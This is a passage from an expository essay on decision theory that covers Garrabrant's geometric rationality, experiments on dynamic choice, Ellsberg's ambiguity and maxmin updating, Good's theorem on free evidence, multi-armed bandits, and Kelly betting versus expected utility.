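Scott Garrabrant accepts the mother's preference without changing the outcomes, and rejects independence. He treats an agent as a collection of parties that may want different things, such as a married couple or the conflicting desires of one person. Each party has a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution P gives each function a weight. The agent finds lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

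G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L}[U(O)] ≤ G_{U∼P} E_{O∼M}[U(O)].

E is the ordinary average over the outcomes O of a lottery, which gives each party's expected utility. G is the geometric mean over the parties. For two equally weighted parties, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Garrabrant calls such an agent geometrically rational. With only one utility function, the formula reduces to expected utility, so he has weakened the theorem's standard instead of replacing it.

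Let Abigail and Benjamin each have utility 1 for getting the treat and 0 otherwise. Giving it to Abigail has the value √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does giving it to Benjamin. Tossing a coin gives each child an expected utility of ½, so the toss has the value √(½ × ½) = ½. The agent prefers the toss to either result, which no agent that satisfies the axioms can do. This preference also violates betweenness, so Gul and Lantto's compromise rules it out.

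The order of the two averages matters. If the agent took the geometric mean of the children's utilities after the coin had landed, one child would always have 0, so the toss would be worth 0. The formula favors equality in the children's expected utilities, not in the utilities they end up with. It is mathematically equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the parties' expected utilities. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* warns that two ideas can be equivalent in this way and still differ, because they can rest on different intuitions.

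In Garrabrant's main example, a couple must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. If he does, they will both move there. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

If California were not a possibility, Alice and Bob would move to Boston, because it would be worth √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40 and Atlanta only √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32. With California possible, if they choose Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.36 and Bob 0.82, for a value of 0.54. If they choose Boston, Alice expects 0.2 and Bob 0.96, for a value of 0.44. They therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob already does well in most cases. This change of choice violates independence.

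Now suppose the job falls through. A dealer who expects the couple to prefer Boston again offers to switch them from Atlanta for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because they still count the worlds in which Bob went to California. He calls them updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned how things turned out. This is Machina's reply, with fairness between the parties as the reason for it.

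Bob might reasonably feel that he has lost twice, since he didn't get the job and has to live in Atlanta because he might have got it. Both could do better if they moved to Boston and Bob compensated Alice, but Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is available. One could also keep the axioms by including "Bob had a good chance of the job" in the outcome, as Broome would. Garrabrant thinks that a single person can treat her own conflicting desires like the two members of the couple. This is harder to defend, because it isn't clear that a desire is owed a turn in the way that Alice is.

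### Which principle people break

Experiments can test which of these replies describes real people. They usually use a simpler relative of the Allais choices called the common ratio effect. In Allais's own version, someone may prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second choice divides the chances in the first by 100, so independence requires the same preference in both. Drawn as a tree, the second choice gives the person a 1% chance of reaching the first choice and otherwise nothing, as in the poor tree.

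In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used four principles of dynamic choice to break the move from one choice to the other into steps. Someone who satisfies all four principles cannot show the common ratio effect.

- Separability: a person chooses the same way after surviving an earlier risk as if there had been no risk.
- Timing independence: she chooses the same way whether she decides after the earlier risk or commits herself before it.
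- Frame independence: committing herself to a later choice is the same to her as choosing between two gambles that each have two steps.
- Reduction: only the final odds of a two-step gamble matter to her.

Paying people for their choices is difficult in such a test. Experimenters often ask each person several questions and pay out on one of them at random, but this turns the session into a large gamble with several steps. The method works only if people treat each question separately, which is itself a principle of dynamic choice. Cubitt and colleagues used real payments in a design that did not presuppose any such principle. They found that people's choices violated timing independence, a principle that most existing theories of dynamic choice include.

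This counts against Machina's and McClennen's replies as descriptions of what people do. In both, agents carry out their plans but violate separability, because a past risk or an earlier plan still affects the later choice. If people violate timing independence, they choose differently when they commit in advance than when they reach the choice itself.

In a related experiment, *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) measured what people would pay for different versions of the same decision problem. Forty students at the University of York bid for three problems in three versions each. In one version, the student would choose after the first chance event, if it went well. In another, she had to commit to a plan before that event. In the third, she chose between two gambles at the start, with no later choice point. The final odds were the same in all three versions.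 The experimenters then picked one of the nine problem versions at random, and the highest bidder for it paid the second-highest bid and played it for real money.

| Chance of reaching the choice | Options there | Mean bid, choosing later | Mean bid, committing first | Mean bid, no later choice point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £4, or an 80% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% | £4, or an 80% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
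| 30% | £4, or a 20% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid much less for the version in which they had to commit to a plan. The differences between the other two versions were not statistically significant. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will prefer later, or may like to put off decisions. Neither explanation fits the last column well, because students in that version also had to choose at the start and still bid almost as much as when they could choose later. They may have disliked something about how the experiment presented a plan.

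The bids were also very high. In the problem with the £40 prize, the better option gives a 6% overall chance of winning it, which is worth £2.40 on average, but students bid between £4.06 and £7.77. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the presentation matters than of how much people value any version.

Hey and Paradiso point out that their result is about which presentation people prefer, while that of Cubitt and colleagues is about what people choose under each one. A person may prefer one presentation and still make the same choice in both, or be indifferent between them and choose differently. Only a difference in choices shows that someone departs from a plan.

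People do not always satisfy reduction either. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave the same people problems with different timings to test dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction together. The size of the probabilities was an important factor in whether people violated reduction. The same person may therefore treat a two-step gamble as a single gamble at some odds and not at others, which makes it harder to assign people to one reply or another.

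## An urn whose proportions are unknown

The Allais contestant knows how many of the 100 tickets win each prize, but a doctor choosing a treatment or an investor choosing a company isn't given the probabilities of the outcomes. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, showed that one can infer an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, provided the preferences satisfy some further conditions.

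### Probabilities from preferences

Savage replaced lotteries with acts. He started from a list of states of the world. Exactly one of them is true, but the agent does not know which. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
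| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's axioms are conditions on the agent's ranking of acts. The most important is the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence. If two acts give the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on those shared outcomes. Another axiom lets us infer from the agent's choices between bets which events she thinks more likely. If the cook prefers a bet that pays $100 when the egg is good to one that pays $100 when it is rotten, she must think the egg is more likely to be good, and she must make the same choice for any other prize she would like to win. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms and a few others ranks acts by expected utility,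 using a single probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique up to the usual changes of scale.

Anscombe and Aumann kept known odds and used them to measure unknown ones. Their agent can bet on roulette wheels with known odds and on horse races with unknown odds. If it is indifferent between winning $100 if a certain horse wins and a 0.3 chance of $100 on the wheel, then its probability for the horse is 0.3. Their proof is much simpler than Savage's and works with finitely many states, whereas Savage needed infinitely many. But it assumes that the agent satisfies independence when it mixes bets on horses, as well as when it mixes bets on the wheel.

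### Impossible acts and small worlds

Both theorems require preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. The omelette table has six different outcomes and two states, which makes 36 acts, and the cook can perform only three of them. As with the impossible lotteries, she has to rank acts that nobody could carry out, such as one that gives her a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

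The list of states also has to cover everything relevant to the decision. Savage discussed this problem using the proverb "look before you leap", which taken literally means choosing a single plan for your whole life after considering every state the world could be in. He thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess this way, and that people have to follow another proverb, "cross that bridge when you come to it", to some extent. He therefore allowed them to apply the theory to a small world, a simplified problem in which each state stands for many states of the full "grand world". For example, the state "the egg is good" includes cases where the guests are hungry and cases where they cancel. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

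A badly chosen small world can give the wrong probabilities without violating any axiom. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 0.4 chance of a drought, and money would be worth twice as much to her in a drought. A $100 bet on drought is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, and a $100 bet against it is worth 0.6, so she bets on drought. If we treat "$100" as the same outcome in both states, her bets fit expected utility, but they imply that the probability of drought is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. To recover her actual probability of 0.4, we would have to describe the outcomes by what the money does for her.

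### Ellsberg's choices

Daniel Ellsberg found a more direct problem in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $90 if it has a winning colour.

| Bet wins on | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
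| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No probability distribution P fits both choices. The first requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which means P(black) > P(red). Changing the utility function doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $90 or nothing.

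In each pair of bets, people choose the one with known odds. The two pairs differ only in whether yellow wins, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty without a single known probability, and "ambiguity aversion" to mean a dislike of it. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe both as ubiquitous in the real world.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that produces Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one, and values an act f at

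V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

which is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. This rule is called maxmin expected utility, because the agent maximizes a minimum. For the urn, C can contain every distribution with P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = q and P(yellow) = 2/3 − q, where q is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If utility equals dollars, the red bet is worth $30 and the black bet nothing, while black-or-yellow is worth $60 and red-or-yellow $30.

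An agent who follows this rule can gain by mixing bets. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her chance of winning is ½q + ½(2/3 − q) = 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $30. This violates independence in the same way as the mother's preference for tossing a coin, but this agent tosses the coin to guard against her ignorance of the urn's contents, not to be fair.

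### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays $90 if the ball is yellow. She can also choose red or black as a second winning colour. If she chooses now, she picks black, because black-or-yellow is worth $60 and red-or-yellow is worth $30.

Now suppose that, before she has to choose, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she has won. If it is not, she updates each distribution in her set by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

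- P(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which is between 1/3 and 1;
- P(black | not yellow) = q/(1/3 + q), which is between 0 and 2/3.

In the worst case, red now has a one-third chance and black has none, so she switches to red. Before the news, fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones, and either colour would have won. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, extra yellow balls can't make up for missing black ones.

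If she foresees the switch, she knows that hearing the news will leave her with a red-or-yellow bet, worth $30. If she chooses before hearing it, her bet is worth $60, so she would pay up to $30, a third of the prize, not to be told.

The amount she would pay depends on how wide her set of distributions is. Suppose she thinks the probability of black could be anything from 1/3 − e to 1/3 + e. Black-or-yellow is still worth 2/3 of the prize, but red-or-yellow is worth 2/3 − e, and she still switches to red after the news for any e above zero. She would pay a fraction e of the prize to avoid the news. If she were sure the urn held between 27 and 33 black balls, e would be 1/30 and she would pay $3.

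If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can end up worse off than she could have been, whatever colour comes up. Suppose she can take a fixed red-or-yellow bet for free or pay $1 for the ticket that lets her choose. She pays because she plans to choose black, but after the news she chooses red. She ends up with the same red-or-yellow bet she could have had for free, and is $1 poorer.

### Good's theorem

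An expected utility maximizer would never pay to avoid the news. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower such an agent's expected utility before a decision. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the proof. Suppose the agent will choose one of several acts and can first learn which of several pieces of evidence is true. Let f(j, k) be the probability of evidence k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given k. Without the evidence, the agent has to choose one act for all cases, so the best it can get is the largest row total. With the evidence, it can choose the best act in each case. The theorem says that

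Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Like the saver with early news, the agent can always ignore the evidence and do as well as it would have done without it.

In Bradley and Steele's example, one urn contains ten black marbles and another contains ten white ones. A fair coin determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. An agent who doesn't know which urn was chosen takes the bet, because its expected value is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If she will learn which urn it is before deciding, she plans to bet only if it is the black one, which raises her expected value to ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

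The theorem assumes that the agent updates by conditional probability and that learning does not change the options or what their outcomes are worth. It therefore does not apply to someone who learns who did it just before reading *Murder on the Orient Express*, because knowing spoils the book. The theorem also assumes that the evidence costs nothing, but a gambler who can learn the odds only by playing has to risk money.

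Ellsberg's urn meets the conditions on the evidence, but the agent does not have a single probability distribution. If she had one, she would prefer black after the news if and only if she had preferred it before. The news would be worth nothing to her, so she would have no reason to pay to avoid it.

### Whether refusing evidence is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that consequences like these count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained the analysis to her without giving her new information. They think a statistician who refused to look at free data should be embarrassed.

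Ulysses also gives something up to limit his later choices, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no problem with this, because the sirens affect him whether or not he approves, just as nicotine affects a smoker. In their view, a set of probability distributions is only the agent's own way of thinking about an urn, which she is free to change. This argument is weaker if she adopted the set because her evidence supports nothing more precise. Replacing the set with a single distribution would make her choices more orderly, but she still would not know how many black balls there are. In their *REJOINDER* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

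They also consider an agent who sticks to her plan. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, will choose red or black. She wins $90 if the ball is the colour she chose. At the start, she can pay a fee to also win $90 if the ball is yellow. If she doesn't pay, she plans to choose red, and she values that plan at $30. If she pays, she plans to choose black, and she values that plan at $60 minus the fee. She therefore pays any fee below $30. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she chooses black if she paid and red if she didn't, although she can't recover the fee and the remaining bets are the same either way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this the sunk-cost fallacy.

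The fee, however, does not affect her choice. If she paid it and got nothing, she would still choose red, and if someone gave her yellow for free, she would choose black. Her choice changes because yellow could have won. She violates consequentialism, as Machina's agent does when he takes account of risks he has already run, and anyone who accepts Machina's defence of him can defend her in the same way.

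Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way for such an agent to update her beliefs so that she is still willing to follow her plan. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, she drops the distributions that would make her change her mind. If yellow would have won, she can drop those with fewer than 15 black balls. Black then has a worst-case chance of 15/45, or 1/3, the same as red, so she is willing to choose it. If yellow would not have won, she keeps all the distributions and chooses red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she receives the same news in both cases but ends up with different beliefs about the urn, depending on whether yellow would have won.

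### Sophistication and its price

Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results reflect trade-offs that naturally come with ambiguity. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) quotes his summary that a theorist can have any two of three things: complete freedom to represent attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency.

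On this view, the agent with the ticket refuses to hear the news because refusing is her only way to bind herself to choose black, not because she dislikes the news itself. If she could hear it and still be bound to choose black, her ticket would be worth $60, the same as without the news. It is worth only $30 if she hears the news and remains free to choose.

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) develops a theory of such sophisticated choosers that does not treat each one as several people in conflict. It starts from the agent's ranking of whole decision trees before any of them begins. Suppose she is indifferent between a tree that will let her choose red or black and one that will let her choose only red, but prefers to either a tree that will let her choose only black. An observer can infer that she expects to choose red if both are available and would like to prevent it.

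He gives an example with a third option, a safe act that pays half the prize if the ball isn't yellow and the full prize if it is. In the worst case, there are no yellow balls and the safe act pays $45. The plan to choose black is worth $60, but the agent knows that she would end up choosing red, so she compares $45 with $30 and takes the safe act. She predicts her own choices correctly, but she gives up $15 compared with the plan she would have liked to follow.

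### Restricting the set of probabilities

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that a maxmin agent can keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency if her set of distributions is rectangular. Suppose she will learn which of two events has happened. Her set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a probability for the first event, a distribution within that event, and a distribution within the second event, each taken from those she considers possible. The least favourable distribution after each piece of news is then also part of the least favourable distribution at the start, so she can plan by working backward.

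The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The probability that it isn't yellow can be as low as 1/3, and so can the probability of red given that it isn't yellow. A rectangular set would have to include the combination of the two, in which red has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The set excludes this combination because the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, so the probability of red must be 1/3.

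If she adds all the missing combinations anyway, P(red) can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1, and P(black) anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is therefore zero for black-or-yellow and one-third for red-or-yellow. She prefers red-or-yellow both before and after the news, so she is consistent, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. She also values a bet on red at only $10, although she knows it has a one-third chance of winning $90.

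The repair is unnecessary if she will learn whether the ball is red, because she knows the probability of red exactly and so the original set is already rectangular. Rectangularity therefore suits an investor who knows what kind of news will arrive each month and whose uncertainty divides into the same monthly steps. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover the other cases, since there is nothing strange about learning that a ball isn't yellow.

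Other models of ambiguity have similar limits. In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent considers several distributions and gives each a weight. It calculates an act's expected utility under each distribution, transforms the results with a curve that penalizes low values, and takes their weighted average. Savochkin and colleagues studied when such an agent can satisfy both principles with a fixed two-stage structure of news. For curves that always bend downward, and under some technical conditions, they found that it can do so only if one stage has no ambiguity, or if the curve has an exponential form and the weights satisfy a condition like rectangularity. They describe this set of cases as narrower than one might have expected.

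### Permission to refuse

Bradley and Steele think it can be rational to have a set of probabilities, but they find it hard to see how it could be worth paying to avoid free evidence. They change the two-urn example so that the agent knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that there are ten black and ten white marbles in all. Before she learns which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black is exactly ½, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. Once she learns the urn, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and it happens whichever urn she learns was selected.

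Without the evidence, a maxmin agent would take the bet and expect to gain 1. With the evidence, the bet could have an expected value as low as −1, so she would turn it down and get 0. She would therefore pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele therefore recommend a more permissive rule. An option is unacceptable only if some other option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. After learning the urn, the agent may bet or not bet, because the expected value of betting ranges from −1 to 3 and not betting is worth 0. Beforehand, she doesn't know which she will do.

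To show how this affects the decision to learn, they compare the set of distributions to a committee in which each member has one distribution. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. She wants the committee to bet if the marble comes from X, where betting would gain 3, and not to bet if it comes from Y, where betting would lose 1. Learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on what the committee does. Not learning is worth 1, minus any payment. Since not learning isn't better in every case, the committee may choose to learn.

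The general proof uses Good's theorem. The acts that a member thinks best after each piece of evidence are all acceptable to the committee, so the committee might choose exactly as she would. If it does, learning is at least as good for her as not learning. No member can therefore think that refusing the evidence is better regardless of how the committee later chooses, so learning is always acceptable. The rule also allows the agent to pay to avoid evidence, but never requires it, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better.

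This solution violates completeness, because the agent has no preference between betting and not betting but doesn't consider them equally good either. The rule also doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices, because it permits both a bet on red, whose chance of winning is 1/3, and a bet on black, whose chance is between 0 and 2/3. An agent who followed it might show the usual pattern, the opposite one, or neither.

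### What people do after the news

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested which principle people give up. In March 2018, 157 people in Rotterdam made bets with a €10 prize. Another 14 participants chose how many cards of each colour to put in the bags, without knowing how this would affect the others' winnings.

One bag contained 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow cards in unknown proportion. The researchers used people's bets on this bag to classify 66 of them as neutral to ambiguity, 51 as averse to it, 12 as seeking it and 28 as mixed.

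Another bag contained 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and the same unknown mix of blue and yellow. People chose one colour to win if the card was odd and one to win if it was even. Choosing blue for one and yellow for the other removed the ambiguity, because it won on exactly 67 of the 200 cards. Choosing red for both won on 66. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let people choose a colour again. Anyone who had combined blue and yellow now held a bet on a single colour with unknown odds.

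An ambiguity-averse person who had combined the colours could keep her colour or switch to red. Keeping it would be dynamically consistent, but if she had chosen red from the first bag, consequentialism would require her to switch. Of the 22 averse people who had combined blue and yellow, 17 switched to red and four kept their plan. Among all 51 averse people, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism, compared with 21% for each among the neutral people. Most people who dislike ambiguity therefore seem to behave more like the agent who switches to red than like Machina's agent.

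Nineteen of the averse people satisfied both principles, but 18 of them had chosen red for both odd and even cards, which gave them a slightly lower chance of winning than combining blue and yellow. This mistake cost them only 5 cents on average, so they may not have thought it worth avoiding. The participants didn't know in advance that they would receive news and choose again, so the experiment can't show whether people foresee that they will switch, or whether they would pay to avoid the news.

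Another explanation of Ellsberg's choices, suggested by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people have learned to be suspicious when offered a bet, because in horse races or used-car sales the other side often knows more or can change the odds. Bleichrodt and colleagues gave participants little reason for suspicion by letting them choose their own winning colours and having the bags filled by people who did not know how the bets worked. About a third were still averse to ambiguity. They may have been following a habit that made sense elsewhere, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose, but they weren't responding sensibly to an actual opponent.

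### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Even an ambiguity-averse agent knows which colours are possible. Suppose someone draws a green ball. If green had never occurred to the agent, she had no bets on it to rank, whereas she could have ranked them if she had considered green and given it a probability of zero. Failing to consider a possibility is called unawareness. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention work by Gilboa and Schmeidler and by Sujoy Mukerji that connects ambiguity and unawareness by tracing ambiguity to relevant states missing from the agent's list.

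Updating by conditional probability cannot account for the green ball, because it only removes states and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding states, called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old states' probabilities the same. If the agent gave red, black and yellow one third each and now gives green 0.1, the other three get 0.3 each. But this can be wrong, because she was told that the urn contained 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow, and the green ball shows that this was false. She now has reason to doubt the number of red balls too, which may change how likely she thinks red is compared with black.

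Utilities are easier to extend. Suppose the traveller, who gave the seaside a utility of 1, the mountains 0.7 and home 0, discovers an island that she likes even more. She is indifferent between the seaside and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the island and a 0.2 chance of home. If the island is now assigned 1 and home stays at 0, the seaside is worth 0.8 and the mountains 0.56. The mountains are still seven tenths of the way from home to the seaside, so the new scale preserves all her old preferences. This assumes that hearing about the island hasn't made the seaside less appealing to her.

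An agent who suspects that her list of states is incomplete could add one called "something I haven't thought of" and give it a probability. But Savage's acts assign an outcome to every state, and she can't say what a bet or a holiday would give her in a state she can't describe. For the same reason, she can't use Good's theorem to decide whether to look for more evidence. To calculate the value of looking, she needs a list of everything she might find and the best act in each case.

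## A gambler who learns by playing

Good's theorem doesn't cover a gambler who has to play an unfamiliar slot machine to learn its odds. David MacIver, in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* (2022), argues that expected utility theory handles such agents badly because it doesn't distinguish preferences at an instant from decisions over time. One of his examples is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. A player who only wants money keeps switching between arms as she tries them out, so a record of her choices contains many cycles.

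### Two pulls of an unknown arm

Suppose a gambler has two pulls and values only her total winnings. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, and otherwise pays nothing. It is equally likely to be good or bad.

The first pull of the risky arm wins with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.45. That is less than the safe arm pays, so with only one pull she should choose the safe arm. With two pulls, she also learns something about the machine from the first.

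- If it wins, the probability that the machine is good rises to 0.40/0.45, or 8/9. The next pull then wins with probability 0.722, so she stays.
- If it loses, the probability that the machine is good falls to 0.10/0.55, or 2/11. The next pull then wins with probability 0.227, so she switches to the safe arm.

Her expected total is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.722 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.05.

| Plan | Expected winnings |
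|---|---|
| Safe arm twice | 1.00 |
| Safe arm, then risky arm | 0.95 |
| Risky arm twice, whatever happens | 0.90 |
| Risky arm, then stay after a win and switch after a loss | 1.05 |

More than half the time, an observer will see her choose the risky arm first and then the safe one. Her plan is a lottery that pays 2 with probability 0.325, 1 with probability 0.125 and 0.5 with probability 0.55. She has not changed her mind, because she preferred this lottery at the start and still wants to follow the plan after a loss. A single utility function over total winnings explains both choices. With a different function, she may prefer a different plan. If her utility were the square root of her winnings, this plan would be worth 0.97 and she would play safe twice.

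The bandit therefore breaks none of the axioms. It doesn't involve unknown odds in Ellsberg's sense, because the gambler knows how likely each kind of machine is, and reduction turns the two steps into a single chance of 0.45. The defence applies the theorem to whole plans instead of single pulls.

MacIver expects this defence. He replies first that people justify the axioms by what happens to agents who make bad decisions, such as falling for a money pump, so they can't appeal to preferences instead when the decisions look intransitive. His second reply is that nobody can extract unlimited money from an agent that learns from its losses. But a money-pump argument needs only one sure loss, and the gambler's switching doesn't expose her to a sure loss. Her preferences are transitive, so her case gives no reason to tolerate intransitive ones.

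His second reply, that the number of possible states of the world is too large for the theory to be practical, is harder to answer. If both arms had unknown odds and the gambler had ten pulls, she could choose among 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits. But only the numbers of wins and losses on each arm matter, so she can find the best plan by working backward through 715 situations. Other problems have no such shortcut. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that there is no efficient way to calculate the exact best policy for an agent that doesn't know how its environment responds to its actions, or that sees only part of its environment.

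### Tasting a durian

MacIver also says that he would probably accept a durian if you offered him one, but would probably refuse a second, because he would have learned from the first that he didn't like it.

We can treat the fruit as a risky arm. Suppose a banana is worth 0.5 to someone, and a durian is worth 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. She thinks she has a 0.45 chance of liking it. If she will only ever have one dessert, she should take the banana. If she will have two, starting with the durian is worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.175, compared with 1 for two bananas. So she accepts the first durian and will probably refuse the second, as MacIver would.

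This repair treats the taste of the fruit as part of the state of the world, so the outcome becomes "eating a fruit I love" rather than "eating a durian". But then she has to know, before tasting anything like a durian, how much she would enjoy it if she liked it. If she can't say whether that would be worth one banana or five, she can't compare the durian with any gamble on bananas, so her preferences violate completeness.

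The repair also assumes that the gambler already had the taste and only discovered it. Someone who comes to like coffee by drinking it every morning may have acquired a new taste, which would make her more like Ulysses than like the gambler. One way to tell the difference is to ask each of them beforehand how much she expects to value the thing later. If the gambler is only learning, the value she gives the fruit now must equal the probability-weighted average of the values she might give it later, as 0.45 is the average of a 0.45 chance of 1 and a 0.55 chance of 0. If the coffee drinker is sure she will value coffee more after a month of drinking it, she expects her tastes to change. We can't tell from a record of what she drank whether she learned her taste or acquired it.

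### The same coin, added or multiplied

Bets can also change later choices by changing how much money the gambler has. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) gives an example in which her wealth grows by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% if it lands tails. On average, each round multiplies her wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series her wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

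In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) compare this with a version in which the amounts stay fixed. The table shows both versions for a gambler who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, assuming she can borrow in the fixed version.

| | Fixed amounts | Shares of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Gain $50 | Gain 50% |
| Tails | Lose $40 | Lose 40% |
| Average final wealth | $600 | about $13,150 |
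| Final wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails | $600 | $0.52 |
| Chance of finishing ahead | 86% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, a few players with long runs of heads become so rich that they raise the average far above what most players get. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its average over many possible results equals its average for one person over a long time. When players bet fixed amounts, the change in wealth per round is ergodic. When they bet shares of their wealth, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, but the change in wealth is not. Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people should maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, which requires knowing how the bets will repeat but doesn't require a utility function.

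A gambler who follows this rule refuses to bet everything she has on the coin. She does best by betting a quarter of her wealth each round. Heads then increases her wealth by 12.5% and tails reduces it by 10%, so it typically grows by √(1.125 × 0.9) − 1, or about 0.6%, per round. Choosing the bet size this way is called the Kelly criterion, which dates from the 1950s.

The advice is the same under expected utility if the gambler's utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Staking everything on a round then changes her expected utility by ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so she refuses. The forum post *Meetup Notes*, which discusses Peters's work, makes the same point and reports being unable to identify the problem Peters sees with expected utility. Someone whose utility is proportional to her wealth would play all 100 rounds, accepting an 86% chance of losing money for a small chance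 of a fortune. The theorem allows this preference without implying that she should have it.

### One bet or a hundred

Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets would win him $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money.

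In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that this was a mistake for anyone who maximizes expected utility. He proved that if a person would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she might reach during a series, she should also refuse the series. The proof works backward from the last bet. Whatever wealth she has after 99 tosses, she would refuse the 100th bet, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to no bets. She can't stop partway through or learn during the series that the coin is biased.

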